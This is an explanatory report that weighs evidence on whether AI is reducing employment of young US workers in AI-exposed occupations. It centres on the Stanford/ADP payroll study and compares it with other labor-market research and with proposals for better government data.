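ADP, the largest payroll company in the US, can count young workers in individual occupations every month, which isn't possible with the official surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its records for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they published in August 2025 and last revised in August 2026. In the latest version, employment of 22–25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed ones.

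The team found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. They also say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap among young workers, and several of their own checks weaken the case that it did.

### The payroll records

ADP's clients in the US employ more than 26 million people, but the study's main sample is much smaller. It includes only firms with payroll records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that new ADP clients aren't mistaken for new hiring. These firms employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month. A second, smaller sample goes back to January 2018 to show trends before the pandemic.

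ADP sorts more than 7,000 job titles into standard occupations. The researchers ranked these occupations mainly by the β score from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into five exposure quintiles. The least exposed quintile includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides, and the most exposed includes accountants, software developers and customer service representatives. The team tracked employment for six age groups within each quintile, starting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

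### Where the 19% comes from

By June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two quintiles of jobs most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young people in the more exposed jobs at the start, there were about 890 by then, about 19% fewer than the 1,100 there would have been if those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones.

Employment in exposed jobs fell by 11%, not 19%. Nearly half of the 19% gap is due to growth in less exposed jobs. Some of that growth may come from young people who couldn't find exposed jobs, in which case the 19% overstates the loss.

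About 57% of the young workers were in the exposed jobs in November 2022, so the decline in those jobs reduced the age group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in the other jobs offset about 4 percentage points of that, leaving the total about 2% lower.

Older workers did better, with employment in the two most exposed quintiles growing by about 10% among people aged 35 to 49. Across all ages, employment at the sampled firms rose about 6%, and it rose about 4% even in the most exposed quintile. The finding of no widespread displacement is based on this overall growth. But the sample is a fixed set of firms, so it could miss some job losses. If a company closed because a competitor used AI to undercut its prices, it would drop out of the sample along with all its jobs. The researchers repeated the analysis with firms that had joined or left ADP, and the pattern among young workers was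 similar.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

Among young workers, the employment gap opened because hiring fell more in the exposed occupations. Separations fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed one. The team counted a hire when a worker first appeared on a firm's payroll and a separation when one disappeared from it. Since 2022, both rates have fallen for all ages and levels of exposure, a pattern economists call a "low hire, low fire" labor market.

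So even if AI caused the whole gap, most of it would be a fall in hiring, not displacement.

A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this gap even if AI had no effect. Everyone in the 22–25 group turns 26 within four years, so the group shrinks unless employers replace them. A warehouse can replace some of them with staff it hired at 19, who turn 22 while working there. An accounting firm that recruits graduates has few such workers, so its number of young employees drops quickly when it stops hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility. They reply that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21, although the numbers there are smaller and more erratic.

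Pay has barely changed. Base salaries followed similar paths in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and so did starting pay for young recruits. The records leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up more of the pay in highly exposed, well-paid occupations, so a cut in either would not show up.

### Is the decline where people automate work?

If AI caused the gap, employment should have fallen most in occupations where AI does tasks in place of people. To test this, the researchers used the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies Claude conversations as automation or augmentation. They compared occupations by the share of their Claude use that was automation, accounting for each occupation's overall Claude use.

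Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation, a typical difference between occupations. The gap was 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 50. Augmentation had no clear relation to young workers' employment, but employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations with more augmentation. Newer Claude data gave similar results.

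This is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously hit young workers hardest in the occupations where people automate most. But the main Claude data are from March 2025, more than two years after the decline began. Some of the automation could therefore be a result of the decline, if companies that were already short of junior staff started giving junior tasks to Claude.

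The geographic pattern also fits an AI explanation. In the states with the highest Claude use per worker, employment of young people in the most exposed quintile fell about 19%, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. It fell 21% in the West and 7% in the South. But states that use Claude heavily may differ in other ways, such as how much remote work or how many technology companies they have.

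### What happens when the researchers add controls

To test other explanations, the team calculated how much employment of young workers had changed since November 2022 in each of about 600 occupations. They compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, then repeated the comparison while adjusting for other differences between the occupations. These estimates use the sample that goes back to 2018.

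| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates were a poor explanation for the especially large decline in entry-level hiring. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries. It may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs, so this check doesn't rule out interest rates as firmly as the nearly unchanged estimate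 suggests.

Accounting for remote work reduces the gap slightly. The gap extends beyond technology. In the sample that starts in 2021, it is 19.3 points with every occupation included, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms. The 2022 change in the tax treatment of software development is therefore unlikely to explain most of it.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most, cutting it in half from −0.18 to −0.09 in the paper's units. The smaller figure is significant only at the weaker 10% level. With all three adjustments, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. Its 95% range runs from a decline of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so the data are compatible with no gap and also with the full gap that the team found without adjustments.

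This imprecision is hard to avoid because there are hardly any graduate jobs with low exposure to compare with the exposed ones. In the least exposed quintile, no occupation has more than 35% college graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked only at occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers was falling overall and exposure made little difference. That looks more like a general problem with graduate hiring than one specific to AI.

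But among occupations where at most 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed shrank while the least exposed grew, and the split extended to workers up to age 30. Pandemic schooling or a weak market for graduates can't easily explain that. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. AI could plausibly explain anywhere from 0 to 18 points of the gap, and these adjustments alone can't narrow that range much.

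### The boom before the decline

Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was already falling relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT. Among young workers, it had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, when office workers kept their jobs more easily than restaurant or factory staff. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and the most exposed occupations have since lost about 17 more points relative to the least exposed.

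Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the later decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped once employment in exposed occupations returned to its pre-boom level. But it continued for more than three years, including after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall.

This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but it doesn't show that anything changed when ChatGPT arrived. The decline continued at about the same pace, with a loss of 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 (a little over 5 a year) and 17 points between then and June 2026 (slightly under 5 a year). The boom may have ended and AI taken over as the cause at around the same time, or a single, older cause, such as remote work, may have been responsible throughout.

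The gap was already growing in early 2023, when few companies could have replaced junior staff with chatbots. The Stanford lab reports on its monthly dashboard that, with the broadest set of adjustments in an earlier version of the study, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The lab attributes the earlier decline mostly to causes other than AI. A later start to AI's effect would fit better with how slowly employers adopted it, but it also means that a gap measured from November 2022 probably includes job losses that AI didn't cause.

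### Missing job titles

About 30% of the workers in the sample have no recorded job title, so ADP can't assign them an occupation. The researchers filled many of these gaps with the worker's most recent earlier title or, if there wasn't one, the next later title. They left out anyone who still had no occupation.

The size of the decline depends on how missing job titles are filled in. In the most exposed quintile, young employment in June 2026 was 8% below its November 2022 level with no filling, 7% below with earlier titles only, and 12% below with both. Employment in less exposed jobs grew in all three cases, so the two groups diverge whichever method is used.

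The extra 5 points from using later titles may partly be an artifact of the method. A worker whose title was missing in 2022 can be counted that year using a title from 2024, but a worker whose title is missing in June 2026 has no later record. The method therefore tends to raise the starting figures more than the final ones, which makes employment growth look weaker than it was. If this bias affects all quintiles about equally, the gap between them should be more reliable than the 11% decline.

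### Are ADP's clients like other employers?

The sample has too many large firms, too much manufacturing, too little retail, and almost no firms with fewer than ten employees. Its total employment grew 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice the 3.1% in the official payroll figures, perhaps because firms that survive for more than five years tend to be healthy.

To check their results against national data, the researchers first tried the Current Population Survey. It included only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, and its estimates for such groups often jumped by 20% or more from month to month. They then turned to the American Community Survey, which is much larger but at the time ran only to 2024.

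Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell behind that in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the national survey. The 95% range for the survey estimate runs from 5.5 points behind to 1.1 points ahead, so it includes zero but not the ADP figure. Counting only full-time employees, as the ADP sample does, barely changes the survey result. The difference varies a lot by industry.

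| Gap between most and least exposed, ages 22–25, 2022–2024 | ADP data | American Community Survey, full-time employees |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 points | −4.9 points |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 points | −1.5 points |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 points | +5.7 points |
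| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |
| All industries | −13.2 points | −1.9 points |

The ADP payroll data and the survey agree closely in white-collar industries, and this is the best outside support for the study. But these industries employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample and only 22% of those in the survey. In schools, hospitals and government offices, the survey shows jobs exposed to AI growing much faster than other jobs. If AI were replacing young office staff wherever they worked, employment should have suffered there too. Perhaps these employers are slower to adopt AI, or demand in their industries outweighed its effect.

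Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the weights it uses to scale up the 2024 responses, and it advises against comparing totals across years where possible. When the researchers counted respondents without the weights, the survey gap grew from 2.2 to 4.7 points. Most of the difference from the ADP data is still unexplained.

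Young people may also have found work outside the sample. If a long-established bank stops hiring junior analysts and a two-year-old startup hires them instead, the ADP sample records only the loss, while the American Community Survey would record no change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the direction of the gap is consistent with other data but its size seems specific to their sample, and they warn against applying it to the whole economy. Multiplying 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs would therefore not give a valid estimate of jobs lost to AI.

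Other government data are mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell 5 points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. But Fairlie and Wu, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026.

### From 13% to 19%

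The study's headline number has risen with each major version, but the researchers changed how they calculate it.

| Version | Data through | Headline gap | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Adjusted for changes at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Adjusted for changes at each firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | No adjustment |

The adjusted measure compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a bank cut all its hiring by a third because business was bad, that cut would not affect the comparison, which would show only the extra decline in exposed jobs. The new measure is the simple ratio of 0.89 to 1.10, so it also includes changes that affected whole firms. By that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew from 15% to 19% over the following 11 months, not from 13%.

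The team says it now prefers the simple measure because it requires no modeling choices. That is an advantage, but the adjusted estimates have also become less stable since the team improved how it matches job titles to occupations and began filling in missing ones. The table converts the team's estimates for workers aged 22 to 25 into approximate percentages.

| Exposure quintile | August 2025 version | Revised data, same firm-size rules | Revised data, looser rules |
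|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | −11% | −5%, not significant | −7% |
| Second most exposed | −10% | −12% | −11% |

The estimate for the most exposed quintile, where AI should matter most, has halved under the original rules about which firms to include, even though the data cover almost another year. This estimate adjusts for trouble at particular firms. The gap without that adjustment has widened, so someone who saw only the headlines would think the evidence had grown stronger with every version.

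The estimate for the second most exposed quintile, which includes many managers, lawyers and graphic designers, has held up. The decline there is oddly larger than in the most exposed quintile, but exposure scores are rough enough that the order of two neighboring groups may not mean much.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, that the sensitivity of the firm-level estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. Brynjolfsson had been more confident in June, when he told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

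Outsiders can't fully check the results, because the payroll records belong to ADP. They can download figures for each occupation and ask for the code, but they can't test other ways of filling in missing job titles or choosing firms. ADP also helps fund the Stanford lab and can review the paper before publication, though only to prevent the release of confidential information.

### The monthly dashboard

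In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the AI Economic Indicators, a free website that tracks AI's effects on the economy. Its Canaries Dashboard repeats the study's main comparisons every month. Two other sections collect surveys of AI adoption and track 12 signs that AI is transforming the whole economy.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that, as of May, seven of those 12 signs showed no evidence of a transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two signs with strong evidence is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. But that share has been rising for a long time, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

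The latest edition of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, dated October 21, 2026, shows the same pattern as the study. Since November 2022, employment of 22–25-year-olds has fallen in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the other three. The differences shrink with age but are faintly visible up to age 34. Employment has fallen substantially among young software developers and customer service representatives, while it has grown more among young home health aides than among older ones.

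The lab's research note gives growth rates for the almost three and a half years to April 2026. Employment among young workers shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Compounded over the whole period, those rates leave young employment in the most exposed occupations about 18% lower relative to the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

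In July, the dashboard added separate figures for men and women. Over the previous year, employment of young women fell 5.4% in the most exposed occupations and 3.6% in the least exposed. Employment of young men fell 3.1% in the most exposed and rose 1.1% in the least exposed. Something other than exposure to AI must have reduced young women's employment in the least exposed occupations, and perhaps in the others too.

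The lab's monthly updates can show quickly whether the gap is growing, but they have most of the study's weaknesses. The lab describes the results as correlations and does not adjust them for education or interest rates. The lab also includes only firms with five years of records and moves that window forward each month, so the set of firms changes slightly between updates. By the end of 2027, the window will no longer reach back to November 2022, and the lab will need a different way to compare employment with its level before ChatGPT.

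## Why do other studies of AI and jobs reach different answers?

Researchers using data other than ADP's have concluded that AI has had no visible effect on jobs, that exposed jobs were already in trouble before ChatGPT, that remote work is to blame, and that the companies spending most on AI are growing. Many of these results are compatible because the researchers counted different things over different periods. But the researchers disagree about how much to blame on interest rates and remote work, and whether companies that use AI cut back on beginners more than other companies.

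### One company, several answers

Suppose a company has 100 employees, 20 of them juniors. Every year, ten juniors leave or are promoted, and the company hires ten more. Then it adopts AI, hires only seven juniors a year, and recruits more experienced people instead.

| What a researcher might count (invented figures) | Before AI | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 100 | 110 | +10% |
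| Junior employees | 20 | 14 | −30% |
| Job advertisements per year | 25 | 30 | +20% |
| Layoffs per year | 0 | 0 | None |

All four rows are correct, but they would lead to very different headlines. None of them includes the graduates the company turned down, and those who take other work don't count as unemployed either.

Timing matters too. Junior hiring drops by 30% immediately, but after one year the company still has 17 juniors, a fall of only 15%.

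Real figures can diverge in the same way. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that in October 2026, job openings jumped in finance and professional services, two fields with many AI-exposed jobs, while hiring and layoff rates held steady. A researcher counting openings would see a recovery in white-collar work that would not appear in the hiring data.

### Little change in the whole workforce

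The Yale Budget Lab looks for AI's effect in the mix of occupations. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of Americans working in the jobs most at risk should be shrinking. But in 33 months of data, the researchers found a broadly stable labor market, as they explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The mix of occupations had changed about as fast as it did after commercial computing took off in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996, according to Brookings' separate review of the research.

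The lab's 2026 tracker, based on the Current Population Survey (CPS), still shows little relationship between occupations' AI exposure and their employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Martha Gimbel and colleagues then adjusted for other differences between exposed and less exposed occupations and found no relationship.

These results count against large-scale displacement, but they are weak evidence about young workers. In the Stanford payroll data, people aged 22 to 25 hold about 7.4% of jobs, and the decline in exposed occupations cut the group's employment by about 6%. That comes to less than 0.5% of all jobs, spread over many occupations and more than three years. The Yale researchers could easily miss a change that small.

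Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) used the same survey to compare unemployment rates. Between 2022 and early 2025, the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. They also checked whether the unemployment figures might be missing displaced workers. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force more often, and they were moving to less exposed occupations less often than in 2018.

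EIG also considered whether AI could be causing job losses in the comparison group. If AI lets a senior analyst take over an assistant's work, the company may cut the assistant, whose own job has low exposure. But industries with many exposed workers had kept adding jobs, so this probably wasn't happening on a large scale.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag tried five exposure scores, and most gave similar results. With two of the five, unemployment rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else.

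More recent data weaken the EIG result. SIEPR's brief, co-written by Erika McEntarfer, the statistics chief Trump fired, extends the series into 2026. The increase since 2022 is now 0.77 points for the most exposed workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed, which narrows the gap between the two groups from 0.64 points to 0.08.

Measuring the rise in unemployment in percentage points rather than as a proportion also makes exposed workers look better off. Their unemployment was lower to begin with, so a rise of the same number of points is proportionally larger for them. This table uses real increases but invented starting rates.

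| Unemployment rate | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate in 2022 | 2% | 6% |
| Rise to early 2025 | 0.30 points, or 15% | 0.94 points, or 16% |
| Rise to 2026 | 0.77 points, or 39% | 0.85 points, or 14% |

With these starting rates, unemployment rose at about the same proportional rate in both groups until early 2025, then much faster among exposed workers. SIEPR concludes that the whole labor market is softening, not that AI is causing job losses. That may be right, since a white-collar slowdown with other causes would produce the same pattern. But the 2025 figures no longer support the claim that exposed workers are doing noticeably better than others.

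Anthropic's study shows that the answer depends on which outcome is measured. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but it found suggestive evidence that employers had slowed hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

*Looking for the Ladder* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026), by the Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, as the Stanford results would suggest. But the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this timing fits rising interest rates better than the arrival of chatbots.

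Google sells AI, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found the same timing with a different measure of exposure.

Frank's team used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in each of 22 broad occupation groups. States report how many people are claiming benefits and what kind of work they last did. The researchers divided the number of claimants from each group by employment in that group. If 2,000 former office workers claimed benefits in a state with 100,000 office jobs, the risk would be about 2%.

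This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap began to close in early 2022, and in some later quarters it disappeared. Among the most exposed groups, the risk stopped rising soon after ChatGPT's launch, at close to pre-pandemic levels. GitHub Copilot was publicly available from June 2022, but a coding tool can't explain why office staff, lawyers and architects were affected too.

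The exceptions were a few states, including California and Washington, where the risk for computer and mathematical workers rose after the launch. Both states have many technology companies, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing alone can't rule out an effect of AI there.

The claims data also miss the workers at the center of the Stanford study. New graduates usually can't claim benefits, and the figures don't separate junior programmers from senior ones, so the team also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier classes to start in highly exposed jobs, but this shortfall also began before ChatGPT. The same classes were underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broad problem for graduates.

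Some of their evidence is consistent with AI having an effect. Graduates whose first jobs were highly exposed to AI used to earn more, and about 70% of that pay advantage disappeared after ChatGPT's release. But graduates whose courses covered more of the skills AI is good at found work faster after the release, although the latest syllabi in the data are from 2017.

How long a study follows graduates can distort its results. When the researchers counted only jobs that began within 12 months, 2023 graduates who went into exposed jobs had again found work faster than classmates who went into other jobs. Without that limit, the 2023 and 2024 graduates in exposed jobs appeared to have taken longer than their classmates, but the job data stop in December 2024, so the researchers could follow these classes for much less time than earlier ones.

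### Are interest rates a sufficient explanation?

Frank's team also tested whether exposed jobs respond more strongly to the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate. Unemployment risk in exposed jobs appears to rise sharply after ChatGPT's release, but the additional rise is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for any such difference.

In the Stanford payroll study, by contrast, adjusting for how occupations had responded to interest rate changes before 2020 barely changed the gap. Frank and colleagues estimated how AI-exposed jobs as a group responded to rates, using data that included the years when AI spread. If AI reduced employment while rates were high, they could have attributed some of that loss to rates. Their adjustment may therefore overcorrect for interest rates, while the Stanford adjustment may undercorrect because it relies on older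 rate changes.

The data from 2024 and 2025 better separate the two causes, because interest rates had begun to fall while AI kept improving. If AI were putting many experienced people out of work, unemployment risk in exposed jobs should have kept rising, but it didn't. This is fairly good evidence about experienced workers, but weak evidence about graduates whom nobody hired.

Employers could have stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) follows both exposure and adoption partly to detect this. But few employers in early 2022 could have been planning for ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to believe it could automate more white-collar work, but didn't change their hiring plans.

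### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder*, by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, confirms part of the Stanford finding but explains it differently. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, juniors' share of hiring fell in jobs exposed to AI, but the shift to remote work can account for the pattern.

In the payroll study, adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only slightly. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Lambert and Schindler looked at juniors' share of new hires, while the Stanford team counted young employees. If the invented company filled every job it advertised, juniors' share of its hires fell from 40% to 23%. Part of that drop came from an increase in experienced hires, which can lower juniors' share even at a company that hires as many juniors as before.

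The harder problem is that most jobs people can do from home are also exposed to AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers need jobs with only one of these features. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, score fairly high on exposure but mostly work in person. Young people should be losing ground in these jobs too if AI is responsible, but should be largely unaffected if the cause is remote work. Because there are few such jobs, a small change in how researchers score occupations could shift much of the estimated effect from one cause to the other.

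A simple remote-work explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because remote work spread in 2020, when young people's employment in exposed jobs was growing unusually fast. Employers may have taken a year or two to notice that remote juniors were learning slowly, but that delay is an extra assumption.

### Companies that hire fewer juniors

Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used American résumés and job advertisements to compare companies that adopted generative AI with companies that didn't. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopters relative to the others, while senior employment hardly changed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

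They also found that ads for junior jobs increasingly left out the tasks that generative AI can do. Higher interest rates could explain why companies want fewer juniors, but they don't so easily explain why the remaining junior jobs involve fewer of these tasks. The comparison of adopters with other companies is less convincing, because the adopters may have been hiring unusually fast before they adopted AI, as the buyers of GitHub Copilot had been before they bought it.

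Lee Tucker's *You're Not Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper from April 2026, avoids the weaknesses of online résumés by using the bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which are based on its LEHD records. Hiring of early-career workers fell in industries more exposed to AI right after ChatGPT's release, but Tucker's adjusted figures suggest that some of the decline may have begun earlier.

Those records don't include occupations, so Tucker had to compare industries within states. This counts a bank's software developers and its security guards as equally exposed to AI. That should make a real effect harder to detect, and it also makes a slump in banking easier to mistake for an effect of AI.

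Danish researchers Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have better-connected data, which links surveys about AI use to administrative records of workers and their employers. In the 2026 version of their study, they found the same divergence between younger and older workers as in the Stanford data, but it was unrelated to whether a company encouraged its staff to use AI.

That result casts serious doubt on the AI explanation. If AI were replacing beginners, companies that promoted its use should have cut back on beginners more than other companies did. If Humlum and Vestergaard hadn't linked surveys to employment records, they would have seen only the age pattern and might have blamed AI for it.

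Frank and colleagues describe a second round of Danish data, in which chatbot use was nearly universal in workplaces that supported it but had no measurable effect on earnings. Chatbot users did earn different wages from non-users, but that difference existed before ChatGPT. Researchers with only a single survey could easily have attributed it to AI.

### Growth at the biggest spenders

In a study for Ramp, the expense-management firm, Ara Kharazian, Lisa Simon and Ryan Stevens examined companies' spending on AI. Employment grew 10% in the two years after companies adopted AI, and the companies that spent the most per employee accounted for the growth, according to SIEPR. Simon, who works at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, is one of Frank's co-authors.

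This doesn't show that AI caused the growth. A company growing 5% a year would add about 10% in two years with or without AI, and fast-growing companies have more money to spend on it.

Two other results point toward growth. In US data through 2024, Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment rose more in the sectors most exposed to AI. Frank and colleagues cite a survey linked to administrative data, which found that occupations that use generative AI more had slightly higher wages and no fall in employment or job openings.

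None of this contradicts a decline in junior hiring. Like the invented company, a business can add staff overall while employing fewer juniors.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

One of the largest estimates of lost jobs comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo co-founded. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs but would have 33.4 million if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

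Only about 700,000 of the 1.5 million difference is an actual fall in white-collar employment, from about 32.6 million in April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added since then if employment had followed the path.

Small changes in the assumed path greatly change the total. The table shows the total if the line starts from actual employment at the end of 2019, runs for about seven years, and rises slightly faster or slower.

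| Assumed yearly growth | Jobs expected by now | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points faster | 33.9 million | 2.0 million |
| As in the report | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.2 points slower | 32.9 million | 1.0 million |
| 0.4 points slower | 32.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 0.65 points slower | 31.9 million | None |

Nobody knows which row is right, because the trend line can't show how fast white-collar employment would have grown without AI. The years from 2005 to 2019 include a deep recession and a long recovery, so a line drawn from 2010 would probably rise faster and imply more missing jobs. But the population is aging and more people are retiring, which could slow growth in any occupation.

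Even with the right path, the gap would include every cause of slower growth. The researchers caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The slowdown seems specific to white-collar work, since the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, but much of the hiring boom was also in white-collar work.

The report also found that in industries where AI use is widespread, entry-level jobs' share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of advertisements, their share would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. This fits the findings on junior hiring, but the change is modest, and the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and early 2022.

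### Which disagreements are real?

| Results that seem to conflict | Main difference | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab: no visible effect. Payroll study: fewer young workers | Whole workforce or one age group | Yes |
| EIG: unemployment rose less in exposed jobs. Frank and colleagues: their advantage shrank | Percentage points or proportions | Yes |
| Ramp: adopters grew. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger: adopters employed fewer juniors | All employees or juniors | Yes |
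| Frank and colleagues: interest rates explain the decline. Payroll study: they don't | Adjustment for rates, and which workers | Only in part |
| Lambert and Schindler: remote work explains the decline. Payroll study: it explains little | Share of hires or number of workers | Only in part |
| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger: adopters cut back more. Humlum and Vestergaard: they didn't | Country, and what counts as adoption | Probably not |

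Data covering more years may also settle some of the disagreement about timing. If AI began to affect young workers only around 2024, as some of the payroll team's adjusted estimates suggest, studies whose data end that year would capture very little of its effect. These include Johnston and Makridis's study and the LinkedIn part of Frank's.

The New York Fed found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates, whereas the payroll study found losses only among the young. Different turnover rates could explain this apparent conflict. In the invented company, half the juniors leave the group each year. Suppose only a tenth of the seniors do. If the company cut hiring by 30% at both levels, it would have 15% fewer juniors after a year but only 3% fewer seniors. A general hiring slowdown in exposed occupations could therefore reduce junior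 employment much more than senior employment. This may account for some of the age gap in the payroll data, even if AI is not especially good at junior work.

The American and Danish studies of adoption are harder to reconcile. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's result could come from which companies chose to adopt AI, as the result of the first comparison of Copilot buyers did. But the more careful Copilot study, which relied on the dates of contract reviews, also found a large drop in junior hiring, so selection may not fully explain the result. The Danish measure may be too loose, since an employer can encourage staff to use chatbots without giving the chatbots any work that juniors used to do.

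## What data have governments been asked to collect, and what have they done?

"We Must Act Now" does not ask for any particular data, but some of its signatories did so ten months earlier. On September 9, 2025, 42 economists and policy experts wrote to Lori Chavez-DeRemer, then the US Secretary of Labor, urging her to make data on AI and jobs a top priority. Acemoglu, Johnson, Bernanke, Stiglitz and Brynjolfsson signed both documents.

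Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, published the 2025 data letter as *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer*. Four of the signatories are Nobel laureates and two, Bernanke and Janet Yellen, once chaired the Federal Reserve, as MacKenzie notes in the press release *Economists to DOL*. The signatories include conservatives such as Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute. They say they disagree about what AI will do to jobs and what the government should do about it, but they agree that the government is not adequately prepared.

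### What the 2025 data letter asked for

Most of the specific requests concern the Current Population Survey (CPS), the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. The signatories want to enlarge its sample, which last grew in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000 households. They also want the Labor Department to deal with falling response rates. Both changes would give researchers more answers from young people in individual occupations, where the survey is weakest.

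In the hypothetical occupation with 400 CPS respondents, employment has to change by about 14% in a year before the survey can reliably detect it. The same formula can be used to calculate how much a larger sample or a higher response rate would lower that threshold.

| Change to the survey | Respondents in the occupation | Margin for a change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 14% either way |
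| Response rate rises from 66% to its 2015 level of 87% | 530 | 12% either way |
| Twice as many households | 800 | 10% either way |
| Both | 1,050 | 9% either way |

Even with both changes, the survey would miss a 4% fall. Detecting one would take about 12 times as many respondents, or 720,000 households at today's response rate. A larger sample would be more useful for measuring broad groups. If the CPS reached 1,600 young workers across all the highly exposed occupations, doubling the sample would cut the margin from 7% to 5%, enough to detect a 6% fall that the survey could easily miss now. A higher response rate would also reduce the risk of bias from differences between people who answer and people who don't, which adding households alone wouldn't fix.

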